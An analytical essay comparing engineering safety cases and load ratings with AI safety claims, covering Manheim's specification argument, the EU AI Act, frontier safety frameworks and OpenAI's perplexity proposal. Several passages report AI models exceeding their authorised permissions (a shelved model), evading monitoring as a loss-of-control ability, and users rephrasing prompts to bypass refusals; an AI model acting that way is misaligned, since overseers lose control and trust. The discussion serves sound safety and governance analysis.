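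In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, and prefers regulators to prescribe a process. In a later message, she argues that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not choose what to tell the regulator and so cannot leave out negative evidence. Her model is the US Navy's programme for keeping its submarines watertight, which relies on strict rules and inspections. The programme began in 1963, and the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under it.

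The claim about process is too strong. Boeing followed a prescribed process for the 737 MAX and still relied on an assumption about pilots that suited the design. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University, replying in *NYTimes* (2014), asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the bias "in spades". Another message to the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, with no sign of a systematic bias in either. This is one engineer's impression, but it suggests that the regimes differ less than they appear to. Wilkinson replies that one set of rules would suit offshore installations less well than submarines, because the installations vary widely and belong to many companies, while the Navy runs a few classes of similar vessels.

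Supporters of safety cases accept that the bias exists and rely on other people to correct it. Wilkinson says British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously for this reason, and criticises Leveson for giving too little attention to the regulator's role. Independent review probably helps, as HSE's 588 serious issues suggest, but the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, argue that safety activities can reassure people without justification, and a review can be one of those activities. A review is useful only if the reviewer has the time to look, the knowledge to spot a shared fuse and the authority to stop the project.

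Searching for defeaters is close to what Leveson wants because it makes finding reasons for doubt part of the job, but the two differ in who does the searching. A designer asked to list objections to a hoist due to ship on Friday may list only those that are easy to answer, so a counter-case by someone who gets credit for finding a fatal flaw is a better test.

Leveson also objects that engineers write safety cases after the design is finished, when a serious flaw is expensive to correct. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Habli and colleagues reject the suggestion that engineers only ever write cases at the end. The method's developers have long insisted that engineers should start the case with the design and keep it current until the system goes out of use. If the hoist's designer had drawn up the table before choosing the wiring,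 moving one cut-out to another fuse would have cost a few pounds. This answers the objection for safety cases written as the method's developers intended, but not for those that companies write late. For a 30-year-old aircraft, engineers can no longer start the case with the design.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

HSE's interim evaluation is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of safety cases. HSE compared the risk before and after the companies' planned improvements at 13 offshore installations whose safety cases contained enough figures. Expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

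That reduction is large, but it is a forecast that includes improvements not yet made. The companies and their contractors calculated both figures. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons. HSE concludes that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since the industry had started making changes right after the Piper Alpha fire. The 13 installations may not be typical either, because HSE chose them for having usable data.

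HSE also commissioned surveys, in which nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, although more than one in five thought HSE itself wrote the safety cases. By the end of 1995, the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

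The accident record cannot show whether safety cases prevent major accidents. British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 33 years since the regulations, but they had only one in the roughly 26 years of production before them. At that earlier rate, the chance of 33 years without such a disaster would be about 28% even if the regulations had achieved nothing. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson points out that they do not correlate with the risk of explosions. Leveson claims in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim. He has a stake in the matter because he helped set up the regime in Britain and later in Australia.

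Later studies rely mostly on opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. In its review of the 2005 version of the regulations, HSE reports that the regime is still generally considered the most effective way to regulate offshore installations. HSE based this on surveys, workshops and its own records, and most of the people it asked were working under the regime.

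Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They say the same of most safety activities, and suggest comparing safety cases with other ways engineers could spend the money, such as following a detailed standard for their industry. A fair test would need two teams to assure the same system in different ways. Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would approve this, because assuring a system once is already expensive.

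## Whether a system without a fixed use can be called safe

The top claim in the hoist's safety case specifies the load, the workshop, the staff and the number of years. The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot write an equivalent claim, because customers will use the model for everything from translating leases to tasks nobody has thought of yet. AI risk researcher David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) that calling such a model safe therefore has no definite meaning.

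### Manheim's argument

Manheim starts from verification. Engineers verify a system by comparing it with a requirement, which makes sense only if the system could fail to meet it. His example is a metal rod rated for a certain load, time and temperature range, all of which engineers can test. The rod fails if it bends too far at the given load and temperature, and the same rod may pass in one temperature range and fail in another. The acceptable amount of bending depends on the larger system that the rod is for, such as a hoist.

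Language models, he continues, have nothing like this. Nobody has specified what a model must do, what it must not do, or where people can and cannot use it, and researchers are still discovering whole classes of failure. Red teams check for many known failures, but they have no standard, fixed in advance, for deciding when a model has passed.

Manheim concludes that without a standard, verifying a model's safety is "meaningless", and that nobody can call a model even "partly safe". He also counts a released model as unsafe unless its developer has stated what it is safe for, verified that claim and told people not to use it for anything else.

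It does not follow from the premises that such a system is unsafe. If nothing would count as failure, "unsafe" has no more meaning than "safe". Treating the system as unsafe does make sense as a rule about the burden of proof. An inspector who finds a hoist with no rating plate will forbid its use without knowing how strong it is, and few engineers would object. But the rule only covers what to do when the hoist's strength is unknown, and doesn't show that the hoist is dangerous.

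### What his critics replied

One commenter argued that a car with a given rod is equally safe whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists, although fitting the rod without a standard would be foolish. Another pointed out that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears. They are right that a thing's strength doesn't depend on a written standard, since the hoist's rod yields at 50 kN whether or not anybody has written that down. Manheim replied that his point was about people's claims and confidence, and conceded that he had communicated it less well than he had hoped.

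Critics also said that people recognise some dangers without a standard. For example, nearly everybody would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth within ten years. Manheim accepted this, because an informal criterion is still a criterion. But he complained that many people who call a model safe have no criterion in mind, and mean only that nobody has convinced them it will hurt anyone.

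A third objection concerned failed attempts to elicit harm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things. A commenter argued that this is evidence about GPT-4, since ARC would have been more likely to succeed with a more dangerous model. The argument is sound, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often the testers would succeed with a dangerous model. Suppose they would never succeed with a harmless one, and an observer initially gives even odds that the model is dangerous. If the testers would succeed with four out of five dangerous models, their failure should lower the observer's probability that this one is dangerous to 1 in 6. If they would succeed with only one in five, the probability should drop only to 4 in 9.

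Manheim called such tests a great idea and pointed out that anyone who runs one accepts that the model could do badly. But then "meaningless" is much too strong a word, because ARC's result does support a claim about GPT-4, as long as the claim covers only the dangers that ARC tried to provoke.

Another critic called standards impossible for AI, and also unnecessary because industries that have them still drift into failure. Manheim answered that such failures show only that standards are insufficient. The critic added that modern software engineers describe use cases instead of writing requirements. In Manheim's experience, they usually do both.

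### Unsafe models and unsafe uses

One commenter agreed with Manheim and went further, writing that, apart from some exotic cases, only the applications of a model can be unsafe, not the model itself. *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), gives the fullest version of this view. Its main example is the *phishing* email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful attachment or link. Such an email may contain only a note that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

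Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and allow exceptions even there. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. In the reply *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. This is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor write, since they do not call work on models useless.

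The view that only applications are unsafe works well for models that write emails, where a person decides what to do with the text, but less well for models that act by themselves. If a model tends to exceed its permissions whenever it has network access, that tendency will be present in every product that gives it that access, much as brittle steel is a hazard in every hoist.

The commenter who said that only applications are unsafe also admired ARC's result because it suggested that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain ways in any system that was not already dangerous without it. The commenter added that such a result would impress nobody in another industry, since a carmaker gets no credit for showing that the entertainment system never drives the car off a cliff. Manheim mostly agreed, but warned that carmakers do not always isolate the entertainment system from the controls as well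 as one would expect.

### What is left of the argument

Late in the discussion, Manheim offered a narrower version of the claim in his title. He said that nobody can claim a system is safe in a specific way unless someone can reasonably say how it could be unsafe in that way.

This version keeps his premise about verification. A claim of safety needs a test that could show it to be false, though the test may be informal. Some system should also be able to pass that test. *Ten Times Safer*, a Changing Lanes newsletter article on driverless cars, suggests that regulators have the right standard when some systems meet it and others can't.

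The premise that models have no specification is less true than it was, because OpenAI has since published a Model Spec. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes it as a set of objectives, rules and default behaviours, including a rule to protect people's privacy. A model can fail to meet such a document, and OpenAI treated GPT-4o's flattery as a failure when it withdrew the update. But the rules mostly concern how a model should behave. They don't limit the model to certain uses, and they set no maximum failure rate like the hoist's, whose cut-outs may fail together on at most 1 overload in 500.

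So the conclusion still holds as a requirement that safety claims be fully specified. "Skilled testers with a week and no access to the model's internal workings could not get it to explain how to make a nerve agent" is a definite claim that a tester could refute. Even one of Manheim's critics called vague claims such as "the safest model yet" close to meaningless. The security company Trail of Bits made a similar point in comments to a US government agency, writing that without legal standards, people can hold AI developers accountable "only insofar as assessing already specified claims".

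### Parts made for unknown uses

The contrast between steel rods and language models is weaker than it seems, because steelmakers do not know whether their rods will hold up hoists or garden gates. Manheim made this point when a commenter objected that cars, unlike language models, have a known purpose. If we could not call something safe without knowing its use, we could not call a steel rod safe either.

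Engineers deal with this by dividing the work. The mill certifies a few properties, such as the stress at which the steel yields. The buyer, who knows the use, checks whether the steel is safe for it, as the hoist's designer did by calculating the rod's strength and comparing it with the hardest pull in a workshop.

More complicated parts need more than a short list of properties. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, car component makers often did not know exactly how customers would use their parts, which caused trouble when the car safety standard ISO 26262 was introduced. Part 10 of the standard addresses this with the *safety element out of context*, which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes as a safety-related element not developed for a specific item (a particular system in a vehicle).

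The maker of such an element assumes a typical use, works out its hazards, and designs the part to meet the resulting requirements. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the buyer receives the assumptions about use, such as how fast the rest of the car must respond, and about the environment, such as electrical limits. The buyer also receives a safety manual that explains how to install, configure and test the part. The buyer must verify every assumption and make sure the finished system fulfils it. Texas Instruments sells one such part, a chip that helps a carmaker reach level B of ISO 26262.

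If the hoist's overload cut-outs had come with such a manual, it might have listed the assumption that the motor cannot run while a cut-out has no power. The designer would then have had a specific reason to check the wiring, and might have found the shared fuse before the electrician did.

Buyers of reused software have similar duties. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* tells them to check that the developer's assumptions and requirements match the new system, then to verify that the software runs correctly on the new hardware and test the combination. Ariane 5 is the standard example of skipping the first check. Engineers can also argue from a record of trouble-free use, which IEC 61508 accepts if the earlier conditions were close enough to the new ones. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list,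 maintains that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any such claim. That seems too strict for correcting a typo in a menu, but it is closer to the truth for a neural network, because developers cannot reliably tell in advance which changes are harmless.

This division of work gets harder as the possible uses multiply. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* gives the example of a flat electric motor for cars, on which one of its authors advised. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or one or two at the rear only. McDermid and colleagues found that analysing all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. Engineers could at least list the motor's arrangements, which is not possible for the uses of a language model.

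### What a rating predicts and a test score does not

One of Manheim's critics noted that it takes very little information to describe almost everything a rod will do. Engineers have a theory of how steel breaks, so they know which properties to measure and how to apply the measurements elsewhere. A rod that holds 40 kN in a laboratory will hold 30 kN in a workshop at a similar temperature, as long as it has not corroded or cracked. No comparable theory links a language model's results on different tasks. A model that solves a hard problem can fail an easier one that is worded differently.

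A score is also an average over a particular mix of questions. Suppose a model fails by giving a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 ordinary medical questions, but to 1 in 20 questions about combining medicines. On a test where 2% of the questions are about combinations, it fails on about 1 question in 500. If a pharmacy then builds it into a help line where half the questions are about combinations, it fails on about 1 in 40. The developer could publish separate rates for the two kinds of question, but only if someone had thought to separate them.

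The consequences of a failure depend on the use as well. McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours, while some attempts to bypass AI safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. But they add that whether the risk is acceptable depends on the context. A user who bypasses the safeguards of a recipe assistant with no other functions may cause only embarrassment.

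The buyer of a model also cannot calculate how a whole product will behave from how its parts behave, whereas the hoist's designer can add up the weights and compare the total with the rod's strength. One speaker at the Software Freedom Law Center's *Software Governance and Automobiles* said that proving a matrix multiplication correct proves nothing about the path an autonomous car computes with it.

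Models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others, so a company choosing a model for everyday programming can learn something from its scores. A commenter on a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested building on this by making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, for example succeeding 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied in another post, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, that this confuses reliability with robustness. A car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail nearly every time at high speed in cold rain. Engineers need to understand how the car works to predict from track tests what will happen in the rain.

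Byrnes describes how engineers do this for equipment that has to work the first time. They calculate the expected result of each test in advance and treat a large mismatch as a sign that their model of the system is missing something, even if the part passes. His former colleagues built a component for NASA's Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked on its first trip into the Sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

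Rods have not always been so predictable. Engineers learned from broken ships and bridges that some steels turn brittle in the cold, and only then could they add a test for brittleness to the specification. Researchers may develop similar knowledge about AI models. McDermid and colleagues think this has begun with work on general causes of failure, such as *distributional shift*, where a system meets situations unlike those in its training data.

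### Four ways to deal with open-ended use

The hoist's designer has four ways to limit what an unknown user can do with it, and AI developers and regulators have proposed an equivalent of each.

| Answer | On the hoist | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the use | A plate that allows 1,000 kg in a dry workshop | Terms that allow only translation |
| Certify each application | An inspector visits every workshop | An assessor approves each product that contains the model |
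| State assumptions and guarantees | The cut-out's safety manual | Documents for companies that build on the model |
| Bound the worst harm | A clutch that slips before the rod can yield | A check that blocks dangerous actions in any product |

### Restricting the use

An *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. For a driverless taxi, it might cover certain streets of Phoenix, at speeds up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather except heavy rain. Engineers need such a description because a car can cause an accident even when every part works. A working camera, for example, may not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

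ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with hazards of this kind. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. If they know a situation is hazardous, they can improve the car or exclude the situation from the conditions the car is designed to drive in. They also look for unknown hazardous situations by testing the car as widely as they can, on roads and in simulation, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

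UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles whose primary author is the engineer Koopman (2023), requires a safety case that covers, among other things, what the vehicle does when it leaves its domain. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark. The manufacturer has to argue that its own criteria are good enough, and an independent assessor checks the argument.

Limiting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, works best for something like a driverless taxi, which can measure its own position and the rain and pull over when either goes out of range. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes defining such a domain for AI systems in general. In a summary of the paper, Khlaaf argues that without one, the number of possible applications makes evaluating a model's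 risks intractable.

A language model cannot detect as easily when it is outside its domain. A developer can limit it to business correspondence, but the phishing email is business correspondence, and the model cannot measure the writer's purpose the way a car measures rain. The domain description may also omit conditions that affect the system. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that these descriptions are based on human understanding of how conditions vary. A neural network may respond to differences that people never thought to describe.

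The other problem is commercial, because much of a general-purpose model's value lies in uses its developer did not foresee. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs companies as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have told Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AI confined to what its developers could describe in advance would not have started such a business.

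### Certifying each application

How strictly the European Union's AI Act regulates a system depends largely on the system's *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that uses the same model to rank recipes is not. High-risk systems will have to meet seven requirements, which do not apply yet. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses the operational design domain to help show that a system meets them.

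Bloomfield and Rushby favour regulating the application, and distinguish the "safe use of AI" from "safe AI". If engineers know a system will plan deliveries, for example, they can identify its hazards, estimate the risks and work out how dependable it has to be. They can put checks around the model without having to trust it. As AI takes over more of a system, developers tend to resort to trying to make the model itself trustworthy, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider intractable.

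Their approach is persuasive for delivery planning but has less to offer for a general assistant, because the application is as open-ended as the model. Suppose the assistant's provider excludes recruitment from its intended purpose, and a small company uses it to rank applicants anyway. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The small company would probably have to document a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The original provider need not hand over its documents if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

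Certifying applications one by one also takes a lot of work. If 10,000 products contain the same model and its developer updates it four times a year, assessors must recheck 40,000 combinations of product and model version annually. They could still miss a defect in the model that makes all the products fail at once, since each assessor sees only one product. Certification would also miss uses that nobody submits for assessment, such as when a fraudster downloads a model to write phishing emails.

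### Stating assumptions and guarantees

An AI developer could treat its model as a safety element out of context and tell customers what it guarantees and what it assumes about their products. McDermid and colleagues consider the analysis of such elements conceptually similar to the tests that AI developers already run. The AI Act requires something similar of providers of general-purpose AI models, who must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, though some free, open-source models are exempt.

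This works best for guarantees that a customer can check. A developer can promise that a numbered version of the model will stay unchanged for a year, or that its output will always follow a given format, since an ordinary program can enforce the format. The developer can also warn of known weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues take distributional shift as an example and ask whether a car trained on French roads would drive safely in Germany. The signs there might be different, or they might be the same signs in a different size, which would change how far away the car can detect them. A warning from the developer would give the carmaker a reason to check for such differences.

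The guarantees customers most want are hard to give. A hospital would like to know that a model will suggest a fatal dose no more than once in a million answers, but the developer doesn't know what the hospital's staff will ask, and the hospital cannot run millions of trials. The developer may instead state the assumption that a qualified person checks every answer. Almost any model is safe under that assumption, but staff in a busy ward who have seen a thousand correct answers may stop checking, as workers may stop testing a hoist's limit switch.

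### Bounding the worst harm

The last answer is to limit what can go wrong in any use. A blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, gives a simple example of a system that is given a photograph and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it may be.

But the limit on harm comes from the use as much as from the two labels. A system that can answer only "cancer" or "no cancer" also has just two outputs, and a wrong one may kill a patient. The designer has to know what people will do with the answer, so this is a case of making one application safe.

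Manheim describes a more demanding version in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. An untrusted AI drives the car, and a simpler program, which engineers have proved correct, blocks any action that breaks a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of the rules sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car in front. The car takes a time t to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front may brake at up to B. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, t is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the car must keep a gap of about 55 metres.

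This is a failure criterion like the one for the rod, and it applies whatever the AI is trying to do. Like the rod's, it depends on its assumptions. If worn tyres reduce b to 4, the car needs 79 metres, and the proof no longer applies if the program still uses 5. Manheim states the broader assumptions, such as working sensors, other drivers who obey the law, and no pedestrians jumping out where the car cannot avoid them. He does not claim that the method solves AI safety in general.

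Developers of a model that can do many kinds of task would need a rule as exact as the one for the gap, but covering every kind of harm. Byrnes considers a ban on breaking the law. If the AI has to obey only the letter of a list of prohibitions, a clever one will find loopholes. If it has to obey the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough without a list, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys that either. A commenter who favours Leveson's methods answered that engineers can specify the outcomes to prevent and the states that could lead to them, instead of everything a system does. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, they might keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

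That is a good answer for an AI agent whose dangerous actions pass through a few controllable points. For example, a company can prevent an agent from spending more than £500 without knowing what it is trying to buy. Text is much harder to control because the harm occurs after a person has read it. Manheim accepts that an AI that explains how to make a biological weapon has only enabled someone else to cause harm. To bound such harm, a developer has to show that the model lacks the knowledge or will not share it, which is the idea behind capability thresholds.

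The AI Act combines this approach with the others. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial methods, and assess and reduce EU-wide risks, whatever the model's eventual applications. Computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. The Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable.

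## Hazard analysis and risk models for general-purpose AI

Because the AI Act sets no acceptable level of systemic risk, developers of the largest models set their own, in documents usually called *safety frameworks*. Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

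### How a threshold works

OpenAI sets out its commitments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It applies only to severe harm, such as an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

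OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for most of these risks. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 1 model is little more useful than a search engine. A tier 2 model gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and the company expects to deal with that risk mainly by monitoring models after release.

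Before a release, OpenAI runs evaluations and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. It also considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a new tier. Reaching a new tier does not by itself stop the release. OpenAI next judges how much risk remains with its safeguards in place, and if that risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it. It also records why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, much as the hoist's designer listed assumptions beside each claim.

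Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version of September 2025, calls the thresholds *critical capability levels*. It adds lower alert thresholds so that testers get a warning before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally graded safeguards in levels named after laboratory biosafety levels. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published plans for improving its safeguards and reports on its models' risks.

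### The Code's terms for accepting risk

The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing a *safety margin*. The margin has to account for the possibility that the model gains abilities after the assessment, that the testers did not bring out everything it can do, and that people get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to reduce it before proceeding.

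An engineer would recognise most of this procedure, but it includes no number like EN 1990's target reliability index or the airliner's safety factor. The Code lets the developer decide both how much risk to accept and how large the margin should be, so two companies could assess the same model, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The Commission would have struggled to justify a number, since nobody has decades of measurements for AI like those aircraft makers have for wing loads. But without a number, the Commission can check a developer's reasoning more easily than it can show that the developer accepted too much risk.

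One example OpenAI gives of its own margins is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't specify how far below the threshold a model must be before OpenAI can rule out that it has crossed.

### Compared with a load rating

| | The hoist's rod | A capability threshold |
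|---|---|---|
| What engineers or developers measure | The pull on the rod | What the model can do, or help somebody do |
| Unit | Kilonewtons | None; test scores stand in for a written description |
| Margin | Strength is 1.67 times the load | A decision to act early when in doubt |
| What happens at the line | The rod yields | The developer must consider stronger safeguards |

The missing unit matters because the descriptions depend on words such as "meaningful" and "many". Two experts who have watched the same novice work with the same model may disagree about whether its help was meaningful, whereas inspectors using the same gauge will agree on whether a rod has carried 50 kN.

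Load tests and tests for dangerous capabilities also err in opposite directions. If a rod holds at 45 kN, its strength is at least 45 kN, so any error underestimates its safety. If testers get a model to do half of a dangerous task, the same model may do the other half with better prompts or tools, so the test may underestimate the danger. OpenAI treats what a model does in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities.

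In the last row, a model that reaches tier 2 causes harm only if someone wants to misuse it, gets past the safeguards and carries out the rest of the plan. The tier more closely resembles a threshold in the law on chemical storage. A European site that holds 10 tonnes of chlorine takes on special safety duties, and these become stricter at 25 tonnes, although 25 tonnes is hardly more dangerous than 24. Such thresholds are useful because they tell companies when to act, and they work well for chlorine partly because it is easy to weigh.

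OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths also resembles the number of deaths in HSE's criterion for major industrial sites. HSE's criterion also limits how often such accidents may happen, but OpenAI gives no such limit.

### Compared with an integrity level

The AI tiers are more like the integrity levels of IEC 61508, because a higher grade calls for stricter protection. But an integrity level grades the protection, such as the hoist's cut-outs, and sets a limit on how often it may fail, whereas an AI tier grades the danger and leaves the required strength of the safeguards to judgment.

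A developer could try to supply that figure. Suppose it estimated that a model without safeguards would lead to one severe attack every 20 years, and was willing to accept one every 2,000 years. The safeguards would then have to stop 99 attacks out of 100. The 20-year estimate would be largely a guess, but testers would have a specific target to test the safeguards against.

Even then, the developer could not interpret the figure as engineers do for a motor's cut-out, because a person can rephrase a request after a model refuses it, whereas an overloaded motor does not adapt to get past the cut-out. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The requirement would have to cover a persistent person's whole series of attempts, and testing single requests could not show that a model meets it.

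### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that failed

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. The model had fallen short in internal tests of *alignment*, which is how well a model does what its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, described the problem as a failure to stay reliably within what the model was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

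OpenAI had a condition that the model did not meet, and the company gave up a product launch as a result. This answers the critics who say that no condition would count as a failure of a general-purpose model. The condition also differed from a capability threshold because it concerned what the model did when it had the opportunity, not what it could do. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control mostly describe abilities, such as evading monitoring, and the company calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. A developer that looked only at such tiers might have added safeguards and released the model.

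OpenAI's framework compares less favorably with the Airbus A380, because everybody knew in advance what load the plane's wing had to hold. The framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its permissions and still count as reliable, so an outsider cannot judge how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If a later model passes, the outsider will not know whether the model improved or the standard became less strict.

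### Perplexity as a gauge

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that has a unit, *perplexity*, which is a long-established measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards partly on it.

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. To calculate perplexity, testers take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all N tokens:

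log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has only two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The average negative log probability is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 4. This matches the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently at around 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as most researchers do, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from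 37% to 47%.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up this proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, and would let the limits change as safeguards improve. This is still an if-then commitment, but its condition would now be partly numerical.

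The number is hard to compare between laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two laboratories' models give the same page the same overall probability, so that the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to −200 for each. The laboratory that divides the page into 250 tokens reports 0.80, and the one that divides it into 200 reports 1.00. The first model appears better by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the two predict the page equally well.

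The laboratories could correct for this by dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens. Differences in data are harder to remove. Mint's *Explained* reproduces a passage in which Pachocki himself lists them among the measure's weaknesses, since developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures. A model trained mainly on code will predict code well and may do worse on novels. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI does not consider the laboratories' scores directly comparable.

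A neutral body could keep a secret text and test every model on it, but developers would have to give that body access to their unreleased models. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its figures because they come from its private code, according to TechCrunch as relayed by the Greek site Infocom. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split up text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the published curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

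A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training and step-by-step reasoning before answering can both make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more. If the industry had set a perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023, it could have made most of that progress without reaching it.

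There is also no theory connecting the score to danger in the way that theory connects stress to the breaking of steel. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Equal improvements in the score also don't mean equal gains in ability. No model can predict a text perfectly, so there is a best possible score, though its value is unknown. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements will bring larger jumps in ability. A margin of 0.02 might therefore be generous today but far too small in two years.

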